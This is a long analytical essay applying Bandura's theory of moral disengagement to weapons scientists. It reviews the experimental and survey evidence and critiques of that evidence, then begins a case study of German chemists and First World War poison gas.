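# Moral disengagement among weapons scientists

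## The eight mechanisms in Bandura's theory

Moral disengagement is a psychological term for the ways people avoid blaming themselves for harmful conduct while keeping the moral standard that condemns it. Albert Bandura, a psychologist at Stanford University, developed the concept mainly from cases of war, terrorism, executions and harmful industries. It is well suited to studying scientists who design weapons. They are rarely present when anyone uses the weapon, they work in large organizations under a government's direction, and many have explained their work by saying that a hostile country was building the same weapon or soon would. Versions of that explanation, the rival-threat narrative, recur from the poison gas of the First World War to present-day arguments about military AI. Bandura's theory concerns what such an explanation does for the person who gives it, whether or not it is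 true.

### Self-sanctions

Bandura starts from the observation that people police themselves. Outside rules and punishments govern most of a young child's conduct, but people adopt their own standards as they grow up. According to Bandura (1999), in *Moral Disengagement in the Perpetration of Inhumanities*, they then watch what they do, judge it against those standards and the circumstances as they see them, and respond to themselves with approval or blame. These responses, called self-sanctions, work largely in advance, because a person who expects to despise himself for an act will usually not commit it. They can also push people to act. Bandura's example is Hugh Thompson, an American helicopter pilot who put his aircraft in the line of fire at My Lai to protect Vietnamese villagers from American soldiers.

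In Bandura's theory, moral standards restrain people only when something activates the self-sanctions attached to them. People can leave these sanctions inactive for one kind of act or victim and keep them active otherwise, so the same person can behave very differently without changing standards. Bandura (2017), in *Disengaging morality from robotic war*, describes American drone pilots who kill during a shift and then go home to their families, turning moral control off and on daily. A gap between principle and conduct is not always discreditable, however. Dahl and Waltzer (2018), in *Moral disengagement as psychological construct*, discuss the leaker Edward Snowden, whom some people call a hero and others disloyal.

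### Four points, eight mechanisms

Bandura groups the eight mechanisms by four points at which people can switch off self-sanctions: how they see the conduct, their own part in it, its outcome, and the victim.

| Point | Mechanism | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| Conduct | Moral justification | Presents harmful conduct as serving a worthy end |
| Conduct | Advantageous comparison | Makes conduct look acceptable by setting it beside something worse |
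| Conduct | Euphemistic labeling | Uses mild, technical or agentless words for harmful things |
| Agent | Displacement of responsibility | Treats an authority as the one who answers for the harm |
| Agent | Diffusion of responsibility | Spreads responsibility over a group or a division of labor until nobody feels it |
| Outcome | Distortion of consequences | Ignores, minimizes or disbelieves the harm that the work does or may do |
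| Victim | Dehumanization | Sees those harmed as less than human, or as an abstraction |
| Victim | Attribution of blame | Holds the victim, the adversary or circumstances at fault for one's own harmful act |

*Mechanisms of Moral Disengagement in Terrorism* (Bandura, 1990) illustrates moral justification with the story of Sergeant York, an American soldier of the First World War. York was deeply religious and had registered as a conscientious objector. After his appeals failed, his battalion commander quoted the Bible to persuade him that a Christian could fight and kill under the right conditions. York prayed at length on a mountainside, concluded that he could serve both God and country by fighting, and became one of the most celebrated soldiers of the war. He kept his religious standard but came to believe that killing in this war satisfied it.

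Advantageous comparison makes harm look small by setting it beside something worse. Defenders of the American war in Vietnam compared its destruction with the Communist "enslavement" from which, they argued, the war was saving the population. Bandura points out that such comparisons depend on first judging that nonviolent means will not work and that the harm will prevent more suffering than it causes. Euphemistic labeling relies on wording instead of argument. Military speakers call a bombing mission "servicing the target," and sentences that leave out the person who acts can have a similar effect. Bandura's comic example is a driver who explained a collision to the police by saying, "The telephone pole was approaching."

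At the second point, the conduct may still look bad, but the person no longer feels responsible for it. Nazi camp commandants' claim that they were only carrying out orders is a plain example of displacement of responsibility. Bandura compares it to Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments, in which the experimenter accepted responsibility for the harm. Bandura's 1999 article adds two points that matter for salaried experts. The first is that authorities seldom accept blame as openly as Milgram did, and often arrange to stay uninformed. During the Iran-Contra affair, an American secretary of state told a presidential adviser, "Just tell me what I need to know." The second is that duty to one's superiors differs from accountability for the effects of one's acts. The most useful subordinate has a strong sense of duty but little sense of accountability, so a person can work conscientiously and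 still displace responsibility.

Diffusion of responsibility occurs when many people share in causing harm, whether in a committee, a crowd or a chain of small tasks, and each feels less responsible for it. Bandura gives the example of a prison guard who strapped condemned men's legs to the chair for executions by gas. "I never pulled the trigger," he explained. "I wasn't the executioner." Each step looks harmless by itself, and people's attention shifts from the purpose of the whole procedure to how well they do their own part.

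Distortion of consequences is easiest at a distance. The tobacco industry spent years disputing that nicotine is addictive and that smoking is a major cause of lung cancer, although its products were killing more than 400,000 Americans a year. Such effort is unnecessary when the harm is out of sight or in the future. Drone pilots are far from their targets but see everything on video, and nearly half of them report high levels of stress. The US Air Force blames workload, but Bandura thinks the pilots are more likely reacting to seeing the people they kill, especially civilians. If Bandura is right, ignorance of the result protects the conscience more than physical distance does. Weapons designers usually work far from the harm and don't know the results.

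The last two mechanisms concern the victim. Dehumanization treats the victim as less than human, as when Greek torturers called their prisoners "worms." Attribution of blame treats the victim as human but at fault. After an IRA bomb killed and maimed people at a war memorial ceremony in 1987, the IRA claimed that a British army scanner had set it off early; the government replied that no such equipment was in use. Bandura also counts as attribution of blame cases in which people see their conduct as forced on them by "compelling circumstances."

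### Why reframing the conduct is the strongest group

Bandura calls the three conduct mechanisms, taken together, the most powerful set. Displacing responsibility or ignoring the outcome removes self-blame and leaves the person feeling neutral, but a person who comes to see the harmful act as a duty also gains self-approval. "What was once morally condemnable becomes a source of self-valuation," Bandura writes, and people then work hard to become good at the harmful activity and take pride in the results. He bases the ranking on this reasoning and cites no experiment in that discussion that compares the groups. The ranking is still plausible. If it is correct, weapons scientists who accept a strong moral justification should sound proud and energetic, while those who rely on orders or ignorance should sound merely untroubled.

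A reader objected that Bandura's drone article questioned the legitimacy of drone warfare. In *Moral disengagement revisited*, Bandura (2017) replied that in war the mechanisms both engage morality in the mission and disengage it from the killing that the mission requires. A soldier defending his country in a just cause may still need moral disengagement to do the job. The same holds for a scientist, so evidence of disengagement is not evidence that the cause was bad.

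The mechanisms also reinforce one another. Blaming people for their own suffering leads others to think less of them, and that contempt becomes a justification for treating them worse. Moral disengagement is usually gradual. People begin with acts that they can tolerate with some discomfort. Repetition reduces the discomfort, and they move on to acts that they would once have refused, often without noticing how much their conduct has changed. The prison guard took part in 126 executions and was paid an extra $35 for each, which he called "a lot of money for baby-sitting." At first he thought about the work after he got home, but later the thoughts went away, "and then, at last, it was just another job."

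### Frank Terpil

Bandura's fullest example of several mechanisms at once comes from the arms trade. After his career at the Central Intelligence Agency ended in disgrace, Frank Terpil sold weapons and equipment for assassination and torture to dictators, including Idi Amin of Uganda. He called his firm Intercontinental Technology and described its trade as meeting "consumer needs," which is euphemistic labeling. He also avoided learning what his customers did with the goods, an example of distortion of consequences. He told an interviewer that he would not have been in the business "if I really thought about the consequences all the time" and that "you have to blank it off."

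Terpil used advantageous comparison when asked whether he had qualms about supplying Amin. He doubted that the people at Dow Chemical had thought about the consequences of selling napalm, or felt any more responsible for its use than he did for the use of his equipment. He also claimed to have helped British and American covert operations, which made his trade seem partly a public service. He worked within a network of manufacturers, shippers, former officials and people who obtained export licenses, each of whom played a small part that looked respectable. *Selective Moral Disengagement in the Exercise of Moral Agency* (Bandura, 2002) concludes that evil on this scale depends on many decent people who each contribute a little and stay indifferent to the suffering they cause together.

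Terpil is an awkward case for the theory. He gave these answers to interviewers after the fact, so they show how he explained his trade, but not necessarily what allowed him to enter it. Moral disengagement also presupposes a standard that the person still holds, and Terpil showed no self-reproach under questioning. He may have disengaged very thoroughly, or he may equally have had few standards to disengage. Weapons scientists who voiced doubts, or who refused one project and accepted another, are better evidence because their standards are visible. Most of them could also point to an enemy that might build the weapon if they did not. Terpil lacked that justification, since he called himself "neutral, and commercial," and no enemy of his country was about to sell torture equipment to Amin in his place.

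### Deterrence and the size of the threat

Nuclear weapons present a harder problem, because their defenders say that the purpose of having them is never to use them. Bandura (1990), in *Selective Activation and Disengagement of Moral Control*, draws on philosophical work about nuclear deterrence, including Gregory Kavka's. In *Moral Paradoxes of Nuclear Deterrence*, Kavka sets out the puzzle of a defender who intends to retaliate if attacked, in order to prevent the attack. If the defender knows that retaliation would be wrong, the intention looks evil. Yet the intention may prevent a terrible offense without harming anyone.

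Sergeant York had to change his mind about killing, but a bomb designer who believes in deterrence can go on thinking that destroying a city would be monstrous, and can give that belief as the reason for building the weapon. It is unclear whether such a designer has morally disengaged at all. The answer depends largely on whether the threat is ever carried out, which the designer does not control.

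The justification for violence also depends on how grave the danger is, and Bandura doubts that people can judge this objectively. "There is much subjectivity in estimating the gravity of potential threats," he warned in the 2002 lecture. In the terrorism chapter, he writes that most people accept violent defense against a grave threat, but that "grave threat" is a slippery criterion, especially when the danger lies in the future. People who already favor a violent option also tend to see a graver threat. In 1999 he added that those who gather and interpret the information may have policy biases, and that a loose historical analogy can sway the judgment. He cites a study by Thomas Gilovich in which people favored more intervention in an international crisis when its description resembled Munich, the 1938 appeasement of Hitler, than when it resembled Vietnam.

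All of these warnings concern threats that people overestimate. People can also underestimate threats, and the theory doesn't show which error is more common. Bandura concedes this when he denies that moral disengagement is literal self-deception. People who accept a moral justification have usually learned it from someone they trust, and the dangers that persuaded them may be "accurate, exaggerated, or just pious rhetoric." A scientist on a secret program has difficulty telling which, because the evidence about the rival normally comes from the government that wants the weapon.

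### "If we don't build it, they will"

The rival-threat narrative often comes down to this one sentence. Taken literally, it is only a prediction about another country and doesn't imply what anyone should do. Listeners fill in the rest, and they can do so with at least four different claims, which belong to different mechanisms.

The claim that the work is defense closely fits moral justification. Bandura's list of purposes that let soldiers kill without self-censure includes protecting cherished values, preserving peace and saving humanity from subjugation. The claim that the weapon would be worse in an adversary's hands than in ours is advantageous comparison, which Bandura explicitly extends to "actual or anticipated threats by one's adversaries." The fit is looser here because the worse thing has not happened. York's contemporaries could look at a war in progress, while a weapons scientist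 compares a real device with an imagined one abroad, and can imagine it to be as bad as the justification requires. Still, both claims reframe the conduct itself, and if Bandura's ranking is right, that kind of reframing gives scientists pride as well as relief.

A scientist who says "the enemy left us no choice" is using attribution of blame. The 1999 article and the 2002 lecture put blaming an adversary, or "compelling circumstances," under this mechanism, and the 2017 drone article places both at the victim point. The claim resembles displacement of responsibility because it also makes someone else responsible. But Bandura defines displacement as shifting responsibility to a legitimate authority on one's own side whose orders one follows, as when a scientist says "the government decided." A rival government gives the scientist no orders. Many scientists will say both, and their government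 can also blame the rival.

Bandura does not always keep to this distinction. In the terrorism chapter, under the heading of displacement, he describes clerics who present terrorist acts as "dictated by their foe's tyranny," and hostage-takers who hold the other side's officials responsible for the hostages' lives. By that usage, blaming a rival could count as displacement. The later texts make the distinction more clearly, and it is worth keeping because the two excuses call for different replies. An appeal to orders raises the question of what a person owes to them, while blaming a rival raises the question of what the rival is really doing.

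Attribution of blame does not fit perfectly either. In the standard case, the victim is at fault, or the perpetrator pretends so. But a bomb or a nerve agent would mostly kill civilians who had no say in their government's weapons program. A speaker who blames "them" for the weapon is using one word for both the rival's leaders and its population. This partly resembles dehumanization, because it treats the victims as an abstraction. Bandura also writes of people who respond to provocation, whereas weapons scientists may be responding to one they only predict.

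The claim that refusing changes nothing does not clearly fit any of the eight mechanisms. A scientist may mean that a colleague would take over the job, so personal refusal would not stop the program. This is sometimes true, but it resembles diffusion of responsibility because it spreads responsibility across many interchangeable workers. Or the scientist may mean that a rival country would build the weapon even if the scientist's whole country abstained. Diffusion does not fit this version, because the rival is not part of the group. Distortion of consequences is closer, since the scientist minimizes the harm of the work by arguing that equal harm would happen anyway, but it fits only if the argument is wrong or the scientist has avoided checking it.

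The four claims are in tension. A scientist who says that the work is vital to the country's defense implies that it makes a difference, which seems to conflict with the claim that refusing to do it would change nothing. Both can be true if the project matters but the individual is replaceable. In that case, though, the scientist takes pride in the project as a contributor while declining blame for it as someone replaceable. The short sentence about the rival makes it easy to do both at once.

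## Evidence from surveys and experiments, and how to tell an excuse from a reason

Most research on moral disengagement has been done on students, schoolchildren, prison staff and the general public, and very little on scientists. It can still show whether the mechanisms affect what people do and whether an outside threat triggers them. It is less helpful for judging whether someone who cites a threat is making an excuse or giving the real reason for the work, and Bandura's critics doubt that researchers can tell the two apart using his methods.

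### Orders, shared responsibility and labels

Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments, which began at Yale University in 1961, are the best-known evidence for displacement of responsibility. The experimenter told each participant to act as a teacher and give a learner in another room an electric shock for each wrong answer, raising the voltage each time, up to 450 volts. The learner was an actor and the shocks were fake. If the participant hesitated, the experimenter told him to continue and took responsibility for what happened to the learner. In the first published version, 26 of 40 men went to 450 volts.

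*Mechanisms of Moral Disengagement in the Exercise of Moral Agency* (Bandura, Barbaranelli and colleagues, 1996) emphasizes how much authority it took to make participants in Milgram's experiments obey, though people often cite the result to show how easily authority can make decent people cruel. The experimenter had to be in the room, repeat his orders and absolve participants of responsibility when they objected. Participants largely ignored or evaded orders given from a distance, and most refused if they could see the learner or had to inflict the pain directly. Weapons scientists do not see the people their weapons will harm, which makes compliance easier, but nobody stands over them for years repeating orders. Displacement of responsibility alone therefore seems unlikely to explain a career in weapons research.

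Alexander Haslam and Stephen Reicher, two social psychologists, think displacement does not explain Milgram's results either. In their view, participants continued because they identified with the experimenter and believed in the scientific cause he represented. *You Are as Evil as Your Social Network*, Vice's interview with Haslam, gives the general conclusion that people become agents of good or evil by identifying with a social order, so their own beliefs matter and they remain responsible for them.

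The main evidence for this reading is the wording of the experimenter's prompts. One of them, "The experiment requires that you continue," appealed to the research. The last one, "You have no other choice, you must go on," was the plainest order of the four. When the psychologist Jerry Burger repeated part of the experiment in the 2000s, nobody who heard the last prompt continued. That comparison is not quite fair, because people heard the fourth prompt only if they had already resisted the first three. Haslam, Reicher and Megan Birney (2014) therefore ran an online version in which each participant received only one kind of prompt. The task was milder, and involved applying insulting words to increasingly likable groups. The appeal to science worked best and the order worked worst.

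Haslam and Reicher also point to comments that participants sent Milgram afterwards, many of which expressed pleasure at having helped with important research. By then Milgram had explained the study and why it mattered, so the comments may reflect his explanation as much as their motives during the experiment.

Haslam and Reicher's explanation relies on moral justification rather than displacement of responsibility. This does not refute Bandura's theory, but it changes what one should expect of scientists. A person who merely obeys will do only what the order requires, while a person who believes in the work will look for ways to help and will solve problems that no superior has noticed. Weapons research needs believers. If Haslam and Reicher are right, a government gets more from its scientists by giving them a cause, such as countering a threatening rival, than by giving them orders.

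Belief in a cause cannot explain the results of Bandura, Underwood and Fromson (1975), however, because all of their participants served the same cause. The participants supervised groups of people who were supposedly making decisions, and punished poor decisions with electric shocks of whatever intensity they chose, though again nobody received the shocks. The experimenters made some participants solely responsible for the shock and had others share the choice with fellow supervisors. Participants also overheard the people they would punish described as perceptive and understanding, as animal-like, or in neutral terms. Shared responsibility and the dehumanizing description both led to stronger shocks, and the description had the larger effect.

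According to Bandura and colleagues, participants who punished a dehumanized group also offered moral justifications for being harsh, while those who dealt with a humanized group condemned such punishment on moral grounds. The insult contained no argument that punishment was right or useful, so participants seem to have supplied one themselves once the victims mattered less to them. When participants were personally responsible and the recipients seemed human, they refused to be cruel even under strong pressure.

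Other laboratory work supports further mechanisms, including euphemistic labeling. Participants attack a person more aggressively when the experimenter gives the assault a harmless name. People who hurt others for gain, or under social pressure, later remember what they heard about the benefits better than what they heard about the harm. A strong sense of personal responsibility restrains people only weakly if they cannot see the harm they do, so a scientist who never sees a weapon's effects may accept full responsibility for it and still feel little restraint.

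In all of these experiments, the experimenters changed the situation and measured the punishment, but they did not measure whether the change had deactivated anyone's self-sanctions. Bandura and colleagues concede that earlier researchers had "presumed rather than assessed" this step. The experiments also lasted only about an hour, and the participants had no careers or colleagues at stake and faced no enemy.

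### What the questionnaires add

Bandura and colleagues tried to fill the gap in 1996 with a questionnaire of 32 statements, four for each mechanism, which they gave to 799 pupils aged 10 to 15 in a town near Rome. The pupils marked how far they agreed with statements such as "It is alright to fight to protect your friends" (moral justification) and "Some people deserve to be treated like animals" (dehumanization). The researchers then compared the scores with accounts of the pupils' behavior from the pupils themselves, their classmates, teachers and mothers. Using several informants strengthens the study, because a child who boasts on the questionnaire may also boast when reporting their own behavior.

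Pupils with higher disengagement scores were more aggressive and broke more rules. The correlation between disengagement and classmates' ratings of aggression was .46 in the last year of elementary school and .29 in junior high school. Gini, Pozzoli and Hymel (2014) later combined 27 samples, with nearly 18,000 children and adolescents, and found an average correlation with aggression of about .28. A correlation of that size is useful for describing groups but not for judging individuals, because the two measures share only about 8 percent of their variation (the square of .28).

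The Italian data also allow a rough test of Bandura's claim that reframing the conduct is the most powerful group of mechanisms.

| Point | Number of statements | Correlation with delinquency | Correlation with aggression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conduct | 12 | .42 | .34 |
| Agent | 8 | .19 | .16 |
| Outcome | 4 | .21 | .15 |
| Victim | 8 | .39 | .33 |

The conduct mechanisms correlated most strongly with bad behavior, but only by a small margin, and the comparison favors them because their scale had three times as many statements as the outcome scale. Longer scales usually measure more reliably and so tend to produce higher correlations. The contrast between the agent and victim scales is more convincing because both had eight statements. Excuses about responsibility correlated much less strongly with bad behavior than contempt for the victim did. This suggests paying more attention to how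 weapons scientists describe the cause and the enemy than to whether they mention orders.

Two other results fit the theory less well. Disengagement is supposed to work by reducing self-blame, but among the junior high pupils its correlation with expected guilt was only −.18. A factor analysis, which looks for answers that rise and fall together, also did not separate the eight mechanisms. It found a single factor, which accounted for 16.2 percent of the variation. The names of the mechanisms are useful for describing what people say, but this study is not evidence that people have eight distinct habits. Because the researchers measured everything at about the same time, they could not show that disengagement came before the misconduct. They advise caution on this point and rely on the laboratory experiments for evidence about the direction of cause.

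Adults who take part in killing as a job are very different from children who fight at school. For *The Role of Moral Disengagement in the Execution Process*, Osofsky, Bandura and Zimbardo (2005) studied nearly 250 prison staff in three Southern US states. They compared execution teams, guards with no part in executions, and support teams who comforted the victims' families and the condemned prisoner. According to La Nación's *Cómo se enfrentan tareas moralmente reprochables*, the questionnaire had 19 statements, including that the Bible requires vengeance for murder, that modern methods of execution keep suffering low, and that murderers have lost their right to life.

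The executioners scored highest on moral, social and economic justifications and on disowning personal responsibility. The support teams were also closely involved, but they rejected disengagement even more firmly than the uninvolved guards did. Disengagement depended more on what staff did at the execution than on how close they were to it. *New Resource*, the Death Penalty Information Center's summary of press coverage of the study, slightly oversimplifies this by describing disengagement as rising the closer staff were to the execution.

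Staff may also have differed before they took the job. *Moral Disengagement*, a set of university lecture notes on moral psychology, raises the objection that people who already believed in the death penalty may be more likely to become executioners. The study took no measurements before staff joined, so it cannot rule this out. The same problem affects studies of any weapons laboratory, because its staff are people who were willing to join and stay.

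It is also unclear whether scientists resemble the execution team. A retiring prison warden remarked that there would be fewer executions if jurors had to draw straws to decide who pulled the switch. A weapons designer is more like a juror than an executioner, because the designer makes a killing possible but someone else carries it out. If only the person who carries out the killing needs strong moral disengagement, designers may need very little.

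### The survey that September 11 interrupted

McAlister, Bandura and Owen (2006) came closest to testing whether an outside threat raises moral disengagement, though they had not planned to. In 2001 they were surveying randomly chosen people across the United States by telephone, with extra samples in Texas, about their attitudes to military force. They had completed about two-thirds of the interviews when terrorists attacked New York and Washington on September 11. They paused for two weeks, then resumed with the same questions.

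Disengagement scores were sharply higher after the attacks. More respondents agreed that the leaders and followers in some countries were "no better than animals," and more thought it justifiable to attack another nation before it could attack the United States. Support for bombing Iraq also rose, and in the researchers' statistical model, the rise in disengagement completely accounted for this increase. Moral justification and dehumanization contributed most.

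"Completely" has a technical meaning here. Let *T* be whether an interview took place before or after the attacks, *M* the disengagement score and *Y* support for bombing. In a simple linear model, the total effect of *T* on *Y* is *ab* + *c′*, where *a* is the effect of *T* on *M*, *b* is the effect of *M* on *Y* among people interviewed in the same period, and *c′* is the remaining effect of *T* on *Y*. Mediation is complete when *c′* is close to zero, which means that once the disengagement score is known, the timing of the interview adds almost nothing to a prediction of support for bombing.

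The evidence for *a*, the link between the attacks and disengagement, is fairly good. Respondents did not choose whether they were telephoned before or after September 11, so *Moral Disengagement* treats the survey as free of the self-selection problem in the execution study. The evidence for *b*, the link between disengagement and support for force, is much weaker. People may have come to favor bombing for other reasons and then agreed with statements that justified it, which would produce the same numbers. The questions also overlap, because someone who thinks that striking first is justifiable is already partway to supporting a strike. Reichert's review of this research, *Moral Disengagement and the Support for Military Force*, concludes that the survey lacks controls for other influences and shows correlation, not causation. That conclusion is right about *b* but too harsh on *a*.

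Even there, "the attacks" covers everything that happened in those weeks, including what leaders said. Cartledge, Bowman-Grieve and Palasinski (2015), in *The Mechanisms of Moral Disengagement in George W. Bush's "War on Terror" Rhetoric*, examined 19 of the president's speeches for the mechanisms. Respondents may have been reacting to such language as much as to the danger. A small experiment that McAlister published in 2001 shows that this is possible. He randomly assigned 73 Texas students to hear a message that either encouraged moral disengagement about military action or urged them to resist it, and their scores moved in the direction of the message. Students who heard the message urging resistance were also more willing to sign a letter supporting their congressman's vote against bombing Yugoslavia. As Reichert notes, the experiment showed only a short-term change.

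Research in other countries is consistent with this broad picture but doesn't establish causation. *Fear of terrorism and its correlates in young men and women*, a comparison of American and South Korean samples, links fear of terrorism to moral disengagement in both countries. In a nine-nation survey reviewed by Reichert, respondents who justified invading another country mostly appealed to self-defense or the defense of others, and less often to revenge, so protection from a threat seems to be the usual justification among ordinary people.

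The 2001 survey therefore moderately supports the idea that a threat raises disengagement, at least for a few weeks and among the public. It concerned an attack that had already happened, whereas the rival-threat narrative usually concerns a weapon that another country might build. It also measured opinion only while the danger was rising, and nobody interviewed the same population after the fear had faded to see whether disengagement fell again.

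### Weighing principles or switching them off

Dahl and Waltzer object to the whole approach. They argue that people hold several moral principles, which sometimes conflict. Most people think it is wrong to lie, and most also think that one may lie to save a life. Someone who does so is still acting on a moral principle, one they consider more important than honesty. On this view, Sergeant York decided which of his principles came first when he chose to fight, rather than disengaging from them.

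In hypothetical dilemmas, such as whether a man may steal a drug to save his wife or whether to sacrifice one person to save five, people often accept violating one moral principle for the sake of another. They have done nothing themselves and their self-respect is not at stake, so a need for excuses cannot explain their answers. In a study by Dahl and his colleagues, participants often expressed conflict about sacrificing one person, even when they concluded that it was permissible. It is hard to see why they would remain uneasy if people could simply turn off an inconvenient principle.

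The more damaging part of the objection is that the word "disengaged" presents a moral judgment as a finding about a person's mind. Bandura argues that jurors in capital cases displace responsibility when they say they are responsible for following the court's instructions and not for the prisoner's death. But that description is correct only if jurors ought to feel responsible for the death, and no psychological measurement can establish that. Dahl and Waltzer suggest that "moral misengagement" would be an equally good name for what Bandura describes, since the researcher has first judged the person's moral view to be mistaken.

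The 2001 survey counted agreement that military force is justified when it prevents more suffering than it causes as a sign of disengagement. Almost anyone who approves of the Allied landings in Normandy would agree with that statement. An American who saw the September 11 attacks might reasonably have concluded that the attackers would kill again and that force could save lives. That conclusion would raise the respondent's score, just as no longer caring about foreigners would, so the score can't distinguish the two. The execution study has the same weakness, since people can reach by argument the view that murderers forfeit their right to life, whether or not that view is correct.

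Bandura begins his reply, printed after the review by Dahl and Waltzer, by accusing theories of moral reasoning of neglecting conduct. He writes that psychologists who study how people reason about dilemmas have rarely measured what the same people do, so the connection between the two is "essentially unknown." This is a fair criticism of the evidence from hypothetical cases. Someone may weigh principles carefully when nothing is at stake, then find excuses when offered a job. But the criticism does not address the charge about the researcher's own moral verdict.

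The laboratory experiments provide a stronger defense. Shared responsibility and an overheard insult both made the 1975 participants harsher, though neither gave them a new principle to weigh. Reichert also describes an experiment by Aquino and colleagues (2007) in which greater awareness of one's moral identity tended to cancel the effect of disengagement on reactions to war. Reminding people that they care about being moral gives them no new information about the war, so it should have made little difference if they had already been weighing all their principles.

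The objection also does not easily explain some results of the 2001 survey. The attacks were evidence about the danger from al-Qaeda, but not about whether the people of some countries are "no better than animals." Support for bombing Iraq also increased, although Iraq had not carried out the attacks. Some respondents may have reasoned that surprise attacks in general were now more likely, or wrongly believed that Iraq was involved. Still, the increased support for bombing Iraq, together with contempt for whole populations, seems to reflect more than a careful weighing of the evidence.

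Dahl and Waltzer's objection holds for much of moral justification and advantageous comparison, where the same words can express either a considered judgment or an excuse. It is weaker against dehumanization, euphemism and the diffusion of responsibility, which change how people act without giving them a reason. The rival-threat narrative depends heavily on justification and comparison, so we can't call a scientist disengaged just for saying that the enemy was building the weapon.

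### Memoirs as evidence

The evidence on most weapons scientists consists of memoirs, interviews, speeches and letters, and nobody can give them a questionnaire while they are deciding. Coding such texts by mechanism of moral disengagement, as Cartledge and colleagues did with Bush's speeches, is a reasonable start. But it identifies only the arguments that a speaker used on an audience, as with the interviews of the arms dealer Frank Terpil.

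Hindsight is the most obvious difficulty. A memoirist knows whether the rival really had a weapon, who won the war and what later generations think of the project. Someone who was unsure about the threat can honestly remember being convinced of it, and someone who had a passing doubt can remember it as a crisis of conscience after the public has turned against the weapon.

Self-defense distorts the record as well. Dahl and Waltzer point out that Bandura relies on public statements by people under attack, such as tobacco executives, who are especially unlikely to admit doubt even if they feel it. A confident published defense is therefore poor evidence that the person had no doubts. An author who has come to oppose the weapon may instead exaggerate how blind they used to be, because this makes their change of mind more striking and their earlier conduct easier to forgive.

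Many memoirs have a co-author, an editor or a translator. This matters most for euphemistic labeling, where the evidence is the choice of words. A journalist helping to write a defector's book may replace flat laboratory language with something more vivid, or add a moral reflection because readers will expect one. Such changes usually affect tone more than facts about dates, places and orders.

The largest gap in the evidence is the people who left no written account. According to a remark published in La Nación, staff never spoke about the execution part of their work, even to their families or each other. Secrecy laws similarly restrict what weapons scientists can say, and many others had no publisher, did not want to explain themselves or felt they had nothing to explain. Leaders, defectors and dissenters are overrepresented among those who did write. The technicians and middle managers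 who made up most of each program are nearly absent, though one would most expect to find diffusion of responsibility among them.

### Four questions for the cases

The same statement can be a reason or an excuse, depending on whether the person's work depends on it. If a rival's weapon was a scientist's real reason for the work, good evidence that no such weapon existed should at least have made the scientist reconsider. If it was an excuse, the scientist could have continued despite that evidence. Four questions follow from this difference and from the weaknesses of the available evidence. They are this report's own test and do not come from Bandura or his critics.

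1. Did the person hold the standard said to be broken?
2. Did the person check the threat or avoid the evidence?
3. Did the person's conduct change when the threat did?
4. Do records of the time match the later account?

The best way to avoid the problem Dahl and Waltzer identified is to ask what the person's own standard was. The chemist must have found nerve gas appalling, or accepted a broader rule that plainly covered it, such as a ban on killing civilians; a modern reader's horror is not enough. Earlier refusals, private doubts and condemnation of the same weapon in enemy hands are good evidence of such a standard. York clearly had one, but Terpil may not have.

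A weapons scientist who is weighing one principle against another needs to know how real the threat is. Asking for intelligence about the rival, talking to people who had seen its laboratories or arguing with skeptics suggests that the scientist had a reason, while avoiding available evidence suggests an excuse. This is hard to judge in secret programs because of compartmentalization, which gives each worker only the information needed for their task. A scientist who asked and got no answer is in a different position from one who never asked, although both ended up equally ignorant. It also matters whether the scientist examined the weapon's likely harm as carefully as the threat. An expert who demands proof that a weapon will kill civilians but accepts a rumor about the enemy's progress is not weighing the two fairly.

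The closest thing to an experiment is a change in the threat that scientists cite to justify their work. If a rival surrenders, abandons its program or proves never to have had one, the justification loses its support while the salary, the colleagues and the interesting problem remain. Leaving at that point, or arguing for stopping, is strong evidence that the threat mattered to the person, while staying is weaker evidence that it didn't, because there may be a new danger, a duty to finish the job or an order that is risky to refuse. A new justification is a warning sign if it appears just as the old one fails and requires exactly the same work. In many cases the threat lasted throughout the person's career, so this test can't be applied.

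Letters, diaries, minutes and reports to superiors can show whether a scientist feared the rival at the time or added that fear to the account later. They can also show that a scientist who later spoke only of curiosity or orders was once afraid. But these records have biases. A director who needs money has good reason to stress the enemy's progress in a memorandum, and a scientist under surveillance will not write down doubts. A private letter to someone with no power over the project is usually better evidence than either. A later account may differ from the records because the scientist forgot, so discrepancies matter most when they all flatter the scientist.

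The answers do not add up to a score. They also do not show whether building the weapon was right, because people can morally disengage even when their cause is just.

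## German chemists and poison gas, 1915–1918

Otto Hahn, the German chemist who later discovered nuclear fission, objected to poison gas before he agreed to work on it. He tells the story in his autobiography, *My Life* (1968). In January 1915 he was commanding an infantry platoon when the army sent him to see Fritz Haber, director of the Kaiser Wilhelm Institute for Physical Chemistry in Berlin, who was recruiting scientists for a special gas unit. Hahn told him that gas would violate the Hague Convention, an international agreement on the conduct of war. Haber replied that the French had already fired gas-filled rifle ammunition, though without much effect, and that gas would save countless lives if it ended the war sooner. Forschung Frankfurt's *Denn schließlich hatte ich doch selbst diese Tragödie mit ausgelöst* (2004) says the argument about saving lives overcame Hahn's doubts.

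Haber's remark about the French is attribution of blame, because he holds the enemy responsible for breaking the rule and presents Germany as merely responding. It is also a version of the rival-threat narrative, though here the rival had supposedly already used the weapon. His claim about saving lives is moral justification, and it includes an advantageous comparison between the soldiers gas would kill and the larger number who would die in a longer war. Neither answer shows that Hahn was wrong about the law.

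### From tear gas to chlorine

*From Berlin-Dahlem to the Fronts of World War I* (Friedrich and James, 2017) traces the German gas program to September 1914, when the war in the West was turning into a trench stalemate. Erich von Falkenhayn, the head of the Supreme Army Command, set up a committee of scientists, industrialists and officers to look for chemical weapons. A sneezing powder and a tear gas had little effect, and Falkenhayn decided to use substances that would "incapacitate permanently." Fritz Haber proposed chlorine, which is heavier than air and sinks into trenches. On April 22, 1915, near Ypres in Belgium, German troops released 150 tons of it from 5,730 cylinders along about six kilometers of front. The cloud reportedly killed about 1,000 Allied soldiers and injured about 5,000.

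The gas troops had moved to the front posing as "disinfection crews." This name is weak evidence of euphemistic labeling, because it was meant to deceive the enemy and may not reflect how the men described the work to themselves. By 1917 Haber's institute had about 1,500 employees in ten departments, some working on attack and others on defense. This division of labor could easily have kept people from feeling responsible, but diffusion of responsibility is also hard to assess because little of the researchers' correspondence survives.

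### What the Hague rules banned

The *Declaration (IV,2) concerning Asphyxiating Gases* (1899) prohibited its signatories from using projectiles whose "sole object" was to spread "asphyxiating or deleterious gases." The regulations attached to the *Convention Respecting the Laws and Customs of War on Land* (1907) forbade "poison or poisoned weapons" and any weapon "calculated to cause unnecessary suffering." The ban on poison is broader than the declaration because it covers any means of delivery, not only projectiles.

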